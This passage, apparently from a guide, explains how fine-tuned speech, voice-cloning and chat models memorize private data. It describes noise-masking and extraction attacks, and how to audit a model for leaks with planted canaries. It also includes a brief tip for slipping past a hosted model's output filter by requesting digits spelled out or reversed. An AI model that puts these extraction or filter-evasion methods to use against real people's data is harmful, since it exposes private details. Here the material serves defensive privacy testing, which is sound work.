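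Schneider, Schoenegger and Bariach (2026), in *Separable Expert Architecture*, keep everything specific to a user in a removable folder of 2 to 5 megabytes. It contains a small LoRA adapter, settings that steer the model's style, and a preference for certain subject areas. The base model and the adapters for subject knowledge never train on user data, so deleting the folder removes what the system learned from that user.

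They checked this with four invented users and two base models. With the folder switched off, the output matched that of a model without personal data closely enough to pass in 82 to 89 percent of comparisons. They attribute the failures to random variation, which is plausible because the software runs the same weights in both cases. One user's folder also had almost no effect on another's output. Neither check tests whether someone can extract private facts from the folder. Schneider and colleagues argue that the shared parts can't leak personal data because they contain none, but acknowledge that a thief could load a stolen folder into a local copy of an open base model.

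Maya's setup already separates her data this way, since her adapter and the base model are in different files. The folder would keep her data apart from other users' data, but information about Ruben, her sister and the other contacts would still be in one adapter inside it.

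## Voice recordings

Suppose Maya's archive also contains 25 hours of voice messages and recorded phone calls. She could use them to fine-tune a speech recognizer, which turns sound into text, to better recognize her accent and her friends' surnames. She could also use them for voice cloning, which turns text into speech that sounds like her, so the bot could answer with voice messages.

If Ruben phones from the hospital, Maya's recording contains his diagnosis, his voice, and perhaps a nurse calling another patient's name in the background. What a model can store from the call depends on its task. A voice-cloning model receives the words as text and learns how they sound, so it mainly stores voices and ways of speaking. A speech recognizer learns to transcribe whatever the recording contains, so Ruben's words are training targets too unless Maya cuts them out. In text fine-tuning, by contrast,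 she could count only her own replies in the loss.

A speech recognizer's input contains the words it has to produce, which should reduce memorization. In Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiment, a model that had the code in its input copied it and barely memorized it. A recognizer can likewise transcribe a clearly spoken "4471" without memorizing it. But if a passing lorry drowns out the digits, the recognizer can get them right only from memory.

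### Replacing a name with noise

*Extracting Targeted Training Data from ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (Amid, Thakkar and colleagues at Google, 2022) describes an attack on a speech recognizer trained on about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks. The researchers took recordings in which a name follows the word "mister", replaced the name with silence or noise, and had the model transcribe the result. When they blanked out "Soames" in one sentence, the model wrote "Havisham", a name from elsewhere in the training data.

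When silence replaced the name in a training recording, the model wrote the correct name 11.8 percent of the time and some name from the training data 55.2 percent of the time. On recordings from outside the training data, it wrote the correct name only 0.9 percent of the time, so few of the correct answers were lucky guesses. When a synthetic voice read the training sentences in place of the original recordings, the rate of correct names fell to 1.6 percent. This limits the danger for Maya's contacts, since Ruben has his own voice messages but already knows what he said in them. The risk is greater if Maya shares a recording with the names bleeped out and also lets people use the recognizer.

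Amid and colleagues then retrained the model with several defenses. The table shows how often each model wrote the correct name for training recordings and what share of words it transcribed wrongly on the harder of two standard tests.

| Training | Correct name, silence | Correct name, other noises | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.8% | 7.9% | 4.5% |
| Names removed from sound and transcript | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
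| Background noise added to some recordings | 12.2% | 13.5% | 4.4% |
| One random word per recording removed from both | 0.1% | 11.9% | 4.5% |
| Random words removed and noise added | 0.3% | 5.9% | 4.6% |

Removing random words taught the model to write nothing when given silence, but it still filled in names when given music or kitchen noise. Combining this defense with background noise roughly halved the leaks for audio other than silence. Only removing the names themselves stopped the attack, and that requires knowing which words to remove.

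A model can also store names from audio alone. Jagielski, Thakkar and Wang (2024), in *Noise Masking Attacks and Defenses for Pretrained Speech Models*, attacked a model that had learned without transcripts. They first fine-tuned it to transcribe speech, using transcribed recordings from which they had filtered out titled names such as "Mister Soames". When they then gave it recordings with the name blanked out, it wrote the correct name for about 1.5 percent of them.

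### Canaries spoken too fast to understand

Planting canaries in audio is harder than in text, because a good recognizer transcribes an ordinary spoken canary correctly whether or not it was trained on it. Wang, Thakkar and Mathews (2023), in *Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It*, solved this by making clips of a synthetic voice reading seven random words at four times normal speed. A model that hadn't been trained on these clips got nearly every character wrong, so an accurate transcript suggested memorization. They planted clips one to sixteen times in the fine-tuning data and ranked each against 20,000 similar clips that the model hadn't been trained on.

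Without a defense, a model with 600 million weights ranked nearly every recording that appeared sixteen times in its training data ahead of all 20,000 comparison recordings. Clipping each recording's gradient almost eliminated the effect, as it did at moderate repetition in text models. The word error rate rose only from 4.00 to 4.09 percent, but training took about twice as long. A faster version, which clips the average gradient of the four recordings on each processor, protected nearly as well, added almost no training time and lowered the word error rate to 3.87 percent.

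Wang, Thakkar and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Train ASR Models that Memorize Less and Perform Better*, found that without clipping, clips planted only once had an average exposure of 4.8, which puts a typical one in about the top 4 percent of its ranking. With the less compute-intensive clipping, they detected no memorization of clips planted up to four times. The speech in those clips was unintelligible, and the model wrote nothing for them.

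The method that takes less compute needs the work to be spread over many processors. On a single graphics card, all the recordings in a batch share one average gradient, and clipping it only makes the update smaller. Maya can get a similar effect at home by processing four recordings at a time, clipping each group's gradient, and adding up the clipped gradients from several groups before she updates the weights.

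The fast clips show what a recognizer can memorize in the worst case, when the audio is almost useless. A recognizer should memorize less from Maya's ten clear readings of her sister's number, though these experiments didn't measure how much less.

### What work on audio language models adds

Newer systems such as Qwen2.5-Omni combine a language model with audio input, so they can transcribe a recording, summarize it or answer questions about it. Test results for these systems are mixed.

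*Membership Inference Attacks against Large Audio Language Models* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) showed that high scores on membership tests can be misleading. On a collection of audiobook recordings, a membership test reached an AUC of 0.94 for one model, but a simple classifier that used only the sound files reached 0.998, because the training and test recordings differed in ways unrelated to memorization. On two datasets without such differences, the tests scored between 0.49 and 0.52, about chance. This criticism doesn't affect noise masking, where the evidence is that the model produces a correct name.

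Dong and colleagues also found that the limited signal disappeared when a synthetic voice replaced the original speaker's. They conclude that the models memorize a particular voice paired with particular words, and suggest disguising voices before training. The result is tentative because the classifier without access to the model did about as well as the membership test on the speech dataset with the clearest signal.

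These models had trained on enormous collections, and fine-tuning on a small one leaves a clearer trace. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AudioTrace*, trained rank-128 LoRA adapters on 640 recordings, about 25 hours in all, in three passes. Each recording came with a transcript, a description and several questions and answers. A tester who had only a recording could hardly tell whether the model had trained on it, with an AUC of at most 0.60. When the tester also had the training questions and answers, the AUC rose to 0.82, and the test identified over 40 percent of the training recordings while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the others. Drowning out the recordings with noise lowered the AUC to 0.58.

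This is the closest match to Maya's 25 hours, although her rank-4 adapter would have far less capacity. Ruben could test whether she trained on his voice message because he has the recording and can type out what he said, but a stranger with only the recording would learn almost nothing.

Recognizers that take text instructions can also leak private words from the prompt. Some users add a list of names or meeting notes to the prompt so that the recognizer spells unusual words correctly. *When Helpful Context Leaks* (Züfle and Niehues, 2026) gives the example of someone who says "Texas" and gets a transcript with "Nexus", the name of a confidential project in the prompt. The paper tested 679 pairs of similar-sounding words on two models. Putting the private word in the prompt caused leaks, and fine-tuning on recordings that contained the word made them considerably more frequent. When the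 word was not in the prompt, fine-tuning caused almost no leaks and still improved recognition. If Maya uses her recognizer to caption a meeting at work, she should leave her contacts' names and news out of its prompt.

### Voice cloning

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing the Whispers*, fine-tuned three voice-cloning models on about five hours of read speech from fewer than fifty people. To test whether a model had trained on a particular speaker, they gave it three short recordings of that person, had it speak the same words, and compared the voices, with an AUC between 0.84 and nearly 1. To test whether it had trained on a particular recording, they compared details such as pitch and pauses, with an AUC between 0.80 and 0.90. The second test still worked when all the recordings came from speakers in the training data, so the models had stored traces of individual recordings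 as well as voices.

The table shows how two defenses affect one model, CosyVoice2. The percentages are the shares identified at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Training | Speaker: AUC | Speakers identified | Recording: AUC | Recordings identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.98 | 85% | 0.90 | 28% |
| Early stopping | 0.90 | 54% | 0.75 | 4% |
| Differential privacy, ε = 10 | 0.54 | 2% | 0.53 | 1% |
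| Differential privacy, ε = 4 | 0.53 | 1% | 0.52 | 1% |

Cai and colleagues warn that differential privacy usually makes generated speech worse. Early stopping protects individual recordings better than it protects speakers, because the model learns a speaker's voice early in training.

If Ruben's voice gets into the training data for Maya's voice clone, someone with a few clips of him could test the clone and discover that Maya has recordings of him. The test can't reveal what he said, since the attacker has to supply the words. The clone may also reproduce background sounds from its training recordings. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) notes that models that generate sound from a description can reproduce their training clips, particularly when content repeats in the training data.

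There is little evidence on the most common kind of voice cloning, which uses only a few minutes of one person's speech. Cai and colleagues pooled recordings from many speakers, and the recognizers above were trained on large collections. In text models, smaller datasets leaked more, so a few minutes of speech may not be safe in Maya's case.

People can clone their voices without using recordings of their private conversations. Current systems can imitate a speaker from one short sample without fine-tuning. For a closer likeness, the speaker can read a novel aloud for half an hour and fine-tune a model on the recording. The clone may sound more like someone reading than someone chatting, but the model can't memorize private details that weren't in the recording.

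### Preparing conversations for training

Real conversations are more useful for training a recognizer. Voice messages are the easiest to prepare, because each file normally has one sender and Maya can keep only the ones she sent. Phone calls need *speaker diarization* software, which cuts a recording into segments, computes a numerical voiceprint for each and groups segments with similar voiceprints. Maya then keeps the group that matches her voice.

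The usual quality measure, the diarization error rate, adds up missed speech, noise mistaken for speech, and speech assigned to the wrong person, as a share of all speech. But Maya mainly needs to know how much of her contacts' speech the software assigns to her. Suppose Ruben talks for 30 minutes and the software assigns 3 percent of it to her. At 150 words a minute, about 135 of his words stay in the training data, enough to reveal a diagnosis. She can reduce this by discarding passages where people talk over each other and the second or so around each change of speaker. She can then listen to a random sample of what remains.

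Even perfect speaker separation doesn't remove what Maya repeats. She never typed the door code in a chat, but people often read a code back over the phone to confirm it. "Four four seven one, got it" is in her own voice, so it stays in the data and becomes a training target.

She therefore has to remove private words from her own speech too. Amid and colleagues used software to find when each word occurs, replaced the names with silence, and deleted them from the transcripts. If Maya silences the code but leaves it in the transcript, she trains the model to produce the code from silence. If she deletes it only from the transcript, anyone who gets the audio can still hear it.

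Dropping whole recordings is simpler. Jagielski and colleagues transcribed their audio automatically and removed every clip whose transcript contained a titled name. The rate of correct names fell from about 1.5 percent to between 0 and 0.3 percent, while the word error rate rose from 4.0 to 4.4 percent. They attribute the remaining leaks to gaps in the name filter or mistakes in the transcripts. Removing repeated phrases worked poorly, since discarding 35 percent of the data removed only 5 percent of the three-word phrases containing names.

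Removing a name from a recording is safer than blurring its sound. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) tested recognizers on speech processed to hide its content. The attacker's recognizer got 13 percent of one group of names right, and 46 percent after fine-tuning on data that contained those names. Maya's contacts know most of the names in her calls, so they could fine-tune a recognizer in the same way.

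Maya might also add the transcripts to her chat model's training data, where they have all the problems of text messages, plus transcription errors. If the software labels Ruben's sentence as Maya's, his words become training targets. If it misspells his name, a search for "Ruben" won't find the passage. It may also write numbers as words, so Maya has to search for "four four seven one" as well as 4471.

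## Testing a model for leaks with planted secrets

None of the experiments so far combined Maya's archive with her base model and her settings, so they can only suggest what her model will leak. To measure it, she can plant canaries, the invented secrets that many of those experiments relied on, in her own training data. The procedure has five steps:

1. List the kinds of private detail in the archive and estimate how often each one comes up.
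2. Invent canaries of each kind and set a random half of them aside.
3. Add the other half to the archive, each as often as a real detail of its kind.
4. Train a model with the final recipe and change nothing else.
5. Score all the canaries, including those set aside, and try to extract them.

An outside tester can do steps 2 and 5 without seeing the archive, if Maya adds the canaries and trains the model herself.

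The canaries left out of training, called *references*, show how the model treats secrets it has never seen. A model trained on 20 invented phone numbers also learns what phone numbers look like, so it will give a new number a higher probability than it did before training. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) argues that a claim of extraction is valid only with such a matched comparison. In the repetition experiment, Noor and colleagues kept 1,000 canaries as references and checked that they didn't differ noticeably from the planted ones in length or mix of email addresses and phone numbers.

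Maya could plant the canaries in the model she intends to use. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* because the test then measures the released model itself. But her bot would also learn about the invented people and might mention them to friends. Training is cheap enough that she can make a separate test model instead, although two models trained the same way don't memorize exactly the same things.

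### Making canaries resemble the real secrets

A canary can give false reassurance if it enters training differently from the real secret. The email experiment in the first section showed that a model barely memorizes a code it can copy from its input. Schwarzschild and colleagues found the same in a 20-billion-weight model that sorted banking questions. The typical code was barely detectable after 64 copies when it was visible in the input, but ranked first among all 10,000 possibilities after 16 copies when it was hidden. If Maya tested only codes that she had repeated after a contact typed them, she would probably find no leak, even if the model had memorized her sister's number from replies in which she gave it from memory.

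Timing also matters. The same model saw each of another set of codes eight times, and Schwarzschild and colleagues varied when. At a constant learning rate, the codes were much easier to detect if all eight copies came in the last fifth of training than in the first fifth. When the learning rate fell toward zero during training, the order reversed. Maya should therefore scatter her canaries at random among the real conversations and keep the learning-rate schedule that she will use for the final model. (Adding more canaries can also change the reading for those already there, so she shouldn't plant far more than she needs.)

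Whether she plants the secrets before or after cleaning the archive depends on what she wants to test. If she adds invented phone numbers before cleaning, the privacy filter will probably remove nearly all of them. She will learn that the filter works on phone numbers, but not what the model does with a number that gets through. To test both, she can plant one set before cleaning and count how many remain, then plant a new set after cleaning and check whether the trained model reveals them.

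### Exposure

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced both the use of canaries to test language models and *exposure*, the score from the first section that reflects how highly the model ranks the true value among all the possible ones:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

Suppose Maya plants an invented phone number and compares it with 999 other random numbers. If the model ranks it first among the 1,000 candidates, the exposure is log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 1, or about 10 bits. At rank 8 it is about 7 bits, and at rank 500 about 1. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses that someone with the model would need.

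A secret that the model never saw is equally likely to rank anywhere in the list, so half of the references should score above 1, a sixteenth above 4 and one in a thousand above roughly 10. If half of Maya's planted numbers score above 7, the model has memorized them. If the planted numbers and the references have similar scores, the test has found no evidence that the model memorized the planted numbers.

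Exposure detects memorization long before anyone would see a leak. Carlini and colleagues planted the sentence "The random number is 281265017" in a collection of financial news. The trained model ranked that number as the most likely of the billion possible ones, an exposure of about 30. But the most probable first digit after "The random number is" was 0, so someone who typed that phrase and took the most probable digit each time would have got a different number.

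For long secrets, testers score only a sample of the candidates. This limits what they can measure, because a number that ranks first among 1,000 might rank only fortieth among 40,000. Carlini and colleagues also estimated values beyond this limit by fitting a curve to the sample's scores.

The largest test in "The Secret Sharer" was of Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which was trained on the messages of millions of users. The researchers planted canaries in the training data between one and 10,000 times. Rare canaries left no measurable trace, and even at 10,000 copies the exposure reached only about 10. That is reassuring for a model trained on billions of word sequences. Maya's model trains on about 12,000 conversations, so a detail that appears in ten of them makes up a far larger share of the training data than it would in Smart Compose's.

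### Trying to get the secrets out

Exposure doesn't measure whether anybody would see the secret. Noor and colleagues found that a score can separate planted canaries from references well without identifying which canaries the model will reveal. Maya should therefore also ask the model for each canary.

In *greedy decoding*, the model always outputs its most probable next token, so one attempt per question is enough. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for privacy tests, says the most widely used measure of memorization is whether such a completion matches the training text. A single wrong token makes this test miss a secret, as in the phone-book experiment. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) gives an example where the correct token was only the second most probable at one position in a training passage, and the greedy output no longer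 followed the passage after that.

Chatbots usually sample their answers at random, and people can ask again. If one attempt reveals a secret with probability q, then n attempts reveal it at least once with probability

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If a model has a 1 in 50 chance of producing a door code on each attempt, 200 attempts have a 98 percent chance of producing it at least once. Since Maya has the weights, she can calculate the chance per attempt, q, without making any attempts. She multiplies the probabilities of the code's digits, then does the same for other ways of writing it, such as "four four seven one". *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a cautious rule that counts a passage as extractable if q is at least 1 in 1,000.

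The results also depend on how the prompt is worded. The strictest test is to prompt the model with the words that came just before the secret, since a contact may have those words on their own phone. Carlini and colleagues planted a sentence with an invented social security number and found that anyone who typed the sentence and the first two to four digits got the rest. Szep and colleagues found that extraction rose sharply as the known text grew from 25 to 50 tokens but little after that, so Maya can stop at about 50.

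Maya can also have the model generate many continuations and pick the most likely one. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) tests this on 1,000 passages from a benchmark for data-extraction attacks, taken from the original training data of a 1.3-billion-weight model. With 20 continuations per passage, the top-ranked one was exactly right for 39 to 51 percent of passages, depending on the sampling method. Choosing the continuation with the highest probability worked about as well as more elaborate ranking methods, which saves Maya some programming.

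Most of her contacts will ask ordinary questions, without knowing the original words or trying to attack the model, so she should test those questions too. For the phone number, she could ask "What's Lena's number?" and "I'm locked out and Lena has the spare key, how do I reach her?" The second question gives the model a reason to help, and a model that declines the first may answer it. She should write several versions of each, in the style her friends use, and ask them as one side of a normal chat.

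### Which invented text gives the strictest test

Mitchell and colleagues compared several kinds of canary. For each kind, they made 6,000 texts of 60 tokens, planted 3,000 among about 466,000 Enron emails, and held out the other 3,000 as references. They planted each text 1, 3, 10 or 30 times and trained a rank-64 adapter on a Gemma model with 12 billion weights, in a single pass over the data. At ten copies, the canaries made up 6.4 percent of the training data.

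They ran two tests on the finished model. In the completion test, the model received the first 50 tokens of a canary and had to supply the last ten. They counted completions that differed from the truth by at most a few tokens, and subtracted the same count for the references. The membership test gave each canary the score

log p(canary | fine-tuned model) − log p(canary | base model).

To summarize the test, they moved a threshold along the scores and recorded the share of planted canaries above it (the hit rate) and the share of references above it (the false alarm rate). They then computed

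μ = Φ⁻¹(hit rate) − Φ⁻¹(false alarm rate)

and kept the largest value. This is the μ from the section on differential privacy, the distance between two bell curves, but measured from an attack instead of calculated from the noise. A value of 0 is no better than guessing. At 1.35, the tester catches 75 percent of the planted canaries while wrongly flagging 25 percent of the references. With 3,000 canaries in each group, perfect separation gives 7.17.

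They also tested whether the text a model generates reveals its training data. They had the fine-tuned model write 100,000 emails, trained a second model on those emails, and ran the membership test on the second model. The table gives the results for ten copies of each canary.

| Canary | μ | Identified at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary | 0.61 | 2% |
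| Real emails kept out of the training data | 1.45 | 12% |
| Real opening, ending written by the model | 2.04 | 17% |
| Written by the model, temperature 0.8 | 1.87 | 17% |
| Written by the model, temperature 1.5 | 2.21 | 21% |
| Written by the model, temperature 2 | 2.50 | 33% |
| Written by the model, temperature 3 | 2.52 | 24% |

Raising the *temperature* setting makes unlikely words more frequent. At 0.8 the model wrote a plausible email about a late propane delivery, and at 2 the text became nonsense after a few sentences. Random tokens made the weakest canaries in this test, probably because the adapter can't easily store text so unlike the base model's training data. An older method that only counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in the generated emails identified 1 to 2 percent of canaries of any kind, hardly more than chance.

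In tests with direct access to the fine-tuned model, the high-temperature texts again gave the strongest membership signal, while those written at 0.8 to 1.5 were the easiest to complete. The best temperature was also lower for smaller adapters. In a Gemma model with a billion weights, a rank-64 adapter most strongly memorized the texts written at temperature 2, while a rank-4 adapter, the size Maya plans to use, most strongly memorized those written at 0.8 or 1. She should therefore write her canaries as ordinary chat messages.

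Weak canaries can make an unsafe model look safe. When Mitchell and colleagues trained with very little differential privacy noise and one copy of each canary, only canaries written by the model raised μ above 1.35. The recipe would have passed a test that used the other kinds, including invented contact details in a fixed template. But a template with a name, an address and a phone number is closer to what Maya wants to protect than an odd email. She can use realistic canaries to estimate the risk to her sister, and add a few dozen distinctive messages to show what the recipe can leak in a bad case.

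### Retraining without one contact

Canaries measure how much a training recipe leaks invented secrets. Maya can also test for leaks of real ones by training a second model without one contact's data and comparing the two models. This takes little time or money because her archive is small, but a large company couldn't afford to do it for each of its users.

The comparison estimates *counterfactual memorization*. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition as the average accuracy on an example of models trained with it, minus the average accuracy of models trained without it. Measuring this for every example requires training many models. The half-and-half comparison by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues needs only two, but it misses repeated details such as the sister's number. Leaving out everything about one person avoids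 this problem.

To test what the model knows about Ruben, Maya

1. deletes her chats with him, and searches all other chats for his name, his nicknames and anything that refers to him;
2. trains three models on what remains, starting each from a different random seed;
3. trains three models on the full archive with the same settings;
4. asks all six the same questions and compares the answers.

The repeated runs show how much the answers vary by chance. Suppose she asks each model a few hundred times how Ruben is doing and counts the replies that reveal he is seriously ill. The table shows how she would interpret some invented results.

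| Trained with Ruben | Trained without Ruben | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2% | The model learned about his illness from the archive |
| 12% | 11% | Both models guess it, or both still have a source |
| 3%, with runs between 1% and 5% | 2%, with runs between 1% and 4% | The difference is within the random variation |
| 0% | 0% | These questions don't bring it out |

For the second row, Maya should also compare how often the models trained without Ruben describe him as ill with how often they describe other friends as ill. If the rates are similar, the claims are guesses. If the claims are mostly about Ruben, her search missed a conversation, and she should look for it before training the final model.

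The tester should look at the absolute probability as well as the difference between models. Suppose a model trained with Ruben's messages gives his mother's door code a probability of 1 in 400, and one trained without them gives it 1 in 10,000. The messages have made the code 25 times as likely, so the model has memorized it. A contact who asks once will almost certainly get a wrong code, but someone with the adapter file can rank all 10,000 codes and may find the right one near the top. That risk might be acceptable for a private bot but not for a published file.

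Testing all 40 contacts separately would take 40 sets of models. Maya can instead leave out four people at a time, provided they don't know each other, and cover everyone in ten sets. Removing a tenth of the archive might change the model's general behaviour slightly, so if the result for one person is worrying, she should confirm it by leaving out only that person.

### Facts that no exact match will catch

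A program can search the model's replies for a planted number such as 4471, but it can't search for every way of saying that Ruben has cancer. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) describes a filter that stopped a model from repeating training text word for word. Users could still get the memorized content by asking for it in a slightly different style.

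A model can't know an invented word from its original training, so a high probability for that word after fine-tuning is evidence of memorization. In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) planted 100 invented patient records, each ending with a made-up drug name such as Mabsartinib, among 5,000 others. They measured the probability of each name after the exact record up to the drug, and again after a question about which medication the patient had been prescribed, with the first letter as a hint. They compared the results with those of the model before fine-tuning, because some of the made-up names were harder to predict than others.

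OpenAI's Privacy Filter, run over the records before training, replaced names, phone numbers and addresses but left the drugs in. The model trained on the filtered records leaked the drugs about as much as one trained on the original records.

An invented illness would work in the same way, but friends describe illness in common words, such as "the lump was lymphoma" or "bald by spring", and a model handles these differently from a made-up name. So she can also give invented friends real illnesses, drawn at random from a list of 32. The model may assign higher probability to common illnesses, but because the draw is random, this affects planted canaries and references equally. The highest possible exposure is log₂ 32, or 5 bits.

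A language model can replace a human reader in judging whole replies for leaks, but two papers found that it makes mistakes. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (2026) asked GPT-4.1 which known facts a text stated. The model found only 66.5 percent of them in the unedited originals, which still contained them all. The paper had required at least 70 percent for a valid judge, so it drew no conclusion from the judging. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compared a model's decisions about leaks with a person's and found mistakes in both directions. The model counted a false but plausible story about someone's parents as a leak, and it narrowly missed a reply that gave the secret away.

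Maya can read a few hundred short replies herself, and she knows which ones are true. She should mix the replies from models trained with and without Ruben and hide which model wrote each, so her expectations don't affect her marks. "He starts treatment on Monday" counts as a leak, but "he's got a bad back" doesn't. If she uses a language model to mark the replies, it should run on her computer, and she should first test it on passages that plainly state the fact and passages that don't.

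### Models that return only text

If a company hosts the model, Maya may see only its replies, so she can't compute exposure. She may also not know how the company trained the model, in which case she can't repeat the training herself. She can still put canaries in the data she uploads.

If a model outputs a planted secret with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per attempt, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. With access to the model's weights, the tester could compute that probability directly in a second.

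*Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (Sun, Zemour and colleagues, 2023) describes the earliest public test of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 through OpenAI's service to sort Enron emails into seven folders. In the training examples, each email was followed by a separator and then the folder name. When the researchers left out the separator, the model wrote free text instead. They made 1,800 requests, half with an empty prompt and half with random snippets from the web, and discarded every personal detail that the model also produced before fine-tuning. This left 256 details that occurred in the training emails, about 4 percent of the personal details in the data. Roughly one in forty of the details the model produced was real.

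The count included company names, dates and sums of money, and only 51 people's names, so it is less serious than it sounds. But the attack required no knowledge of the emails, and few people would expect an email sorter to write emails.

In a second experiment, they trained the model on 149 emails to write an email's body from its subject line. It reproduced more than a quarter of the details in those emails, and nearly as many when the subject lines were new. They didn't subtract the details that the original model also produced. The Enron emails have been public for years, so GPT-3's original training data may have included some of these details. Maya can avoid this doubt by asking the company's original model the same questions and counting how many planted canaries and how many references each model reveals.

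Hosted services may also filter their replies, which can hide a leak. To get around a filter that looks for exact matches, she can ask for the digits spelled out, in reverse order or in another language. This could show her whether a weak filter is all that protects her sister, before a contact finds out.

Mitchell and colleagues' second-model test also works on text alone, but they needed 100,000 generated emails to run it. With three copies of each canary, it identified no more than 3 percent of the planted texts at a 1 percent false alarm rate. Maya could run it if she planned to publish text written by her model, but for a bot that answers friends, direct questions are a better use of the requests.

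### Keeping the test from leaking

Canary tests are harmless to record because the secrets are invented. Mitchell and colleagues point out that testers can read, share and repeat canaries freely. Recording tests on real details is risky, because a file with the question, the true answer and the model's reply gathers the archive's most sensitive contents in one place and labels them.

Maya should keep the real details in one encrypted list, give each a number, and record only that number, the rank and whether the reply revealed the secret. Scrambling the secrets with a one-way code doesn't protect short ones, since anyone could scramble all 10,000 possible door codes and find the match. Some training tools send sample outputs to an online dashboard, so she should turn that off before she starts.

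The test models need the same care as the archive. Comparing a model trained on Ruben's messages with one trained without them shows what his messages added, so a thief who has both could look for the words whose probability differs most. Maya should delete the extra adapters, their intermediate versions and the archives from which she removed people as soon as she has written down the results. An outside tester can work with the canaries alone. If the tester also has to try the real details, they can ask the questions while Maya marks the answers.

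### Testing Maya's three secrets

Maya invents 40 people for each kind of secret, plants 20 of them and keeps the other 20 as references. The 60 planted people add 280 conversations to her 12,000, about 2 percent of the enlarged archive.

| | Like her sister's number | Like the door code | Like Ruben's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| How she plants it | Ten replies of hers to differently worded questions | One message from a contact, which she answers without repeating the code | A friend's announcement, the friend's later joke, and her own message to someone else |
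| Added conversations | 200 | 20 | 60 |
| Candidates | 1,000 random phone numbers | All 10,000 codes | 32 illnesses |
| Highest exposure | 10 bits | 13.3 bits | 5 bits |
| Direct test | "What's Lena's number?" and the opening of the original reply | The contact's message up to the code | "What's wrong with Tom?" |
| Indirect test | "How can I reach Lena tonight?" | "How do I get in to water the plants?" | "Should I ask Tom along on Saturday?" |
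| What counts as a leak | The digits in any spacing or spelled out | The same | Any reply that reveals the illness, as judged by a reader |

She plants these canaries after cleaning, so the phone numbers stand for a number that her search missed. She should expect the model to reveal some of them, going by the repetition experiment. If it does, any other number she repeated ten times and forgot to delete could come out too, which is a reason to search the archive again for repeated digits. It wouldn't mean that her sister's number is still in the model, since she deleted it. To check that, she should also score her sister's real number among 1,000 candidates. If it ranks near the top, a copy survived the cleaning.

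The planted door codes should score about the same as the reference codes, because the loss excludes contacts' messages. If the planted codes score clearly higher, she should first suspect that the contacts' messages became training targets by mistake, perhaps because of a wrong user ID. To measure the effect of such a mistake, she can train one more test model with everyone's messages as targets and see how much the scores rise.

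The diagnoses are the hardest to judge. Exposure over 32 illnesses might show a weak signal even when no reply mentions an illness, and a reply might reveal that somebody is very ill without naming the disease. For Ruben, she relies on the models trained without him. If models trained on the cleaned archive mention his health more often than those models do, she looks again for messages like "poor thing, his hair", deletes them and retrains.

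After any change to the recipe, she should test it with newly invented canaries. If she adjusts the settings until one set of 60 canaries stops leaking, those settings may work only for that set. Noor and colleagues chose their settings by how well the models did their ordinary tasks, and ran the privacy tests only after the models were final.

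## How much a leak test on a small model can prove

Suppose Maya runs these tests and none of her 60 planted secrets comes out. If her recipe leaked 5 percent of such secrets, the test would still find nothing 4.6 percent of the time (0.95⁶⁰). She can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the true rate is below about 5 percent. If none of n secrets comes out, the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

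Her 60 secrets are also of three kinds, and failing to extract a door code is weak evidence about a phone number she repeated ten times. For the 20 secrets of one kind, the limit is 14 percent. The same calculation applies to larger studies. Noor and colleagues extracted nothing in 9,600 attempts on privately trained models, but those attempts covered 800 different secrets. Counting each secret once, the limit is 0.4 percent.

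These limits account only for bad luck in the choice of canaries. If Maya's questions were poor, adding more canaries would only help her measure more precisely what those questions can extract.

### Turning hits into a lower limit on epsilon

When a test does find something, the result also puts a floor under epsilon. Differential privacy restricts every rule for sorting canaries into "trained on" and "not trained on":

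hit rate ≤ e^ε · false alarm rate + δ.

As before, the hit rate concerns the planted canaries and the false alarm rate the held-back ones. Rearranged, this gives

ε ≥ ln((hit rate − δ) / false alarm rate).

The tester can only estimate both rates from a sample, so a careful calculation uses the lowest plausible hit rate and the highest plausible false alarm rate. For example, a test might use 100 planted and 100 held-back canaries and a threshold fixed in advance. If 30 planted canaries and no held-back ones score above the threshold, the true hit rate could be as low as 22 percent and the true false alarm rate as high as 3 percent. The natural logarithm of their ratio is about 2, so epsilon is at least about 2. Each limit holds with 95 percent confidence, so both hold together with at least 90 percent confidence.

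The largest epsilon the test can show also depends on the number of canaries. If all 100 planted canaries score above the threshold and all 100 others score below it, the limits are 97 and 3 percent, and the test shows an epsilon of at least 3.5. With 1,000 of each, the same result shows an epsilon of at least 5.8. If Maya's training software reports an epsilon of 5, a test with 100 canaries of each kind can't disprove it, even if a bug switched off the noise and the model memorized everything. She would need about 450 of each. Mitchell and colleagues say a real audit should treat any model near this maximum as unsafe anyway, so the maximum matters mainly to someone checking a claimed guarantee.

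With 20 planted door codes and 20 held-back ones, Maya would learn almost nothing from this formula. If the model reveals six planted codes and no held-back ones, the lowest plausible hit rate and the highest plausible false alarm rate are both 14 percent. The lower limit on epsilon is then zero, even though the model has revealed six codes.

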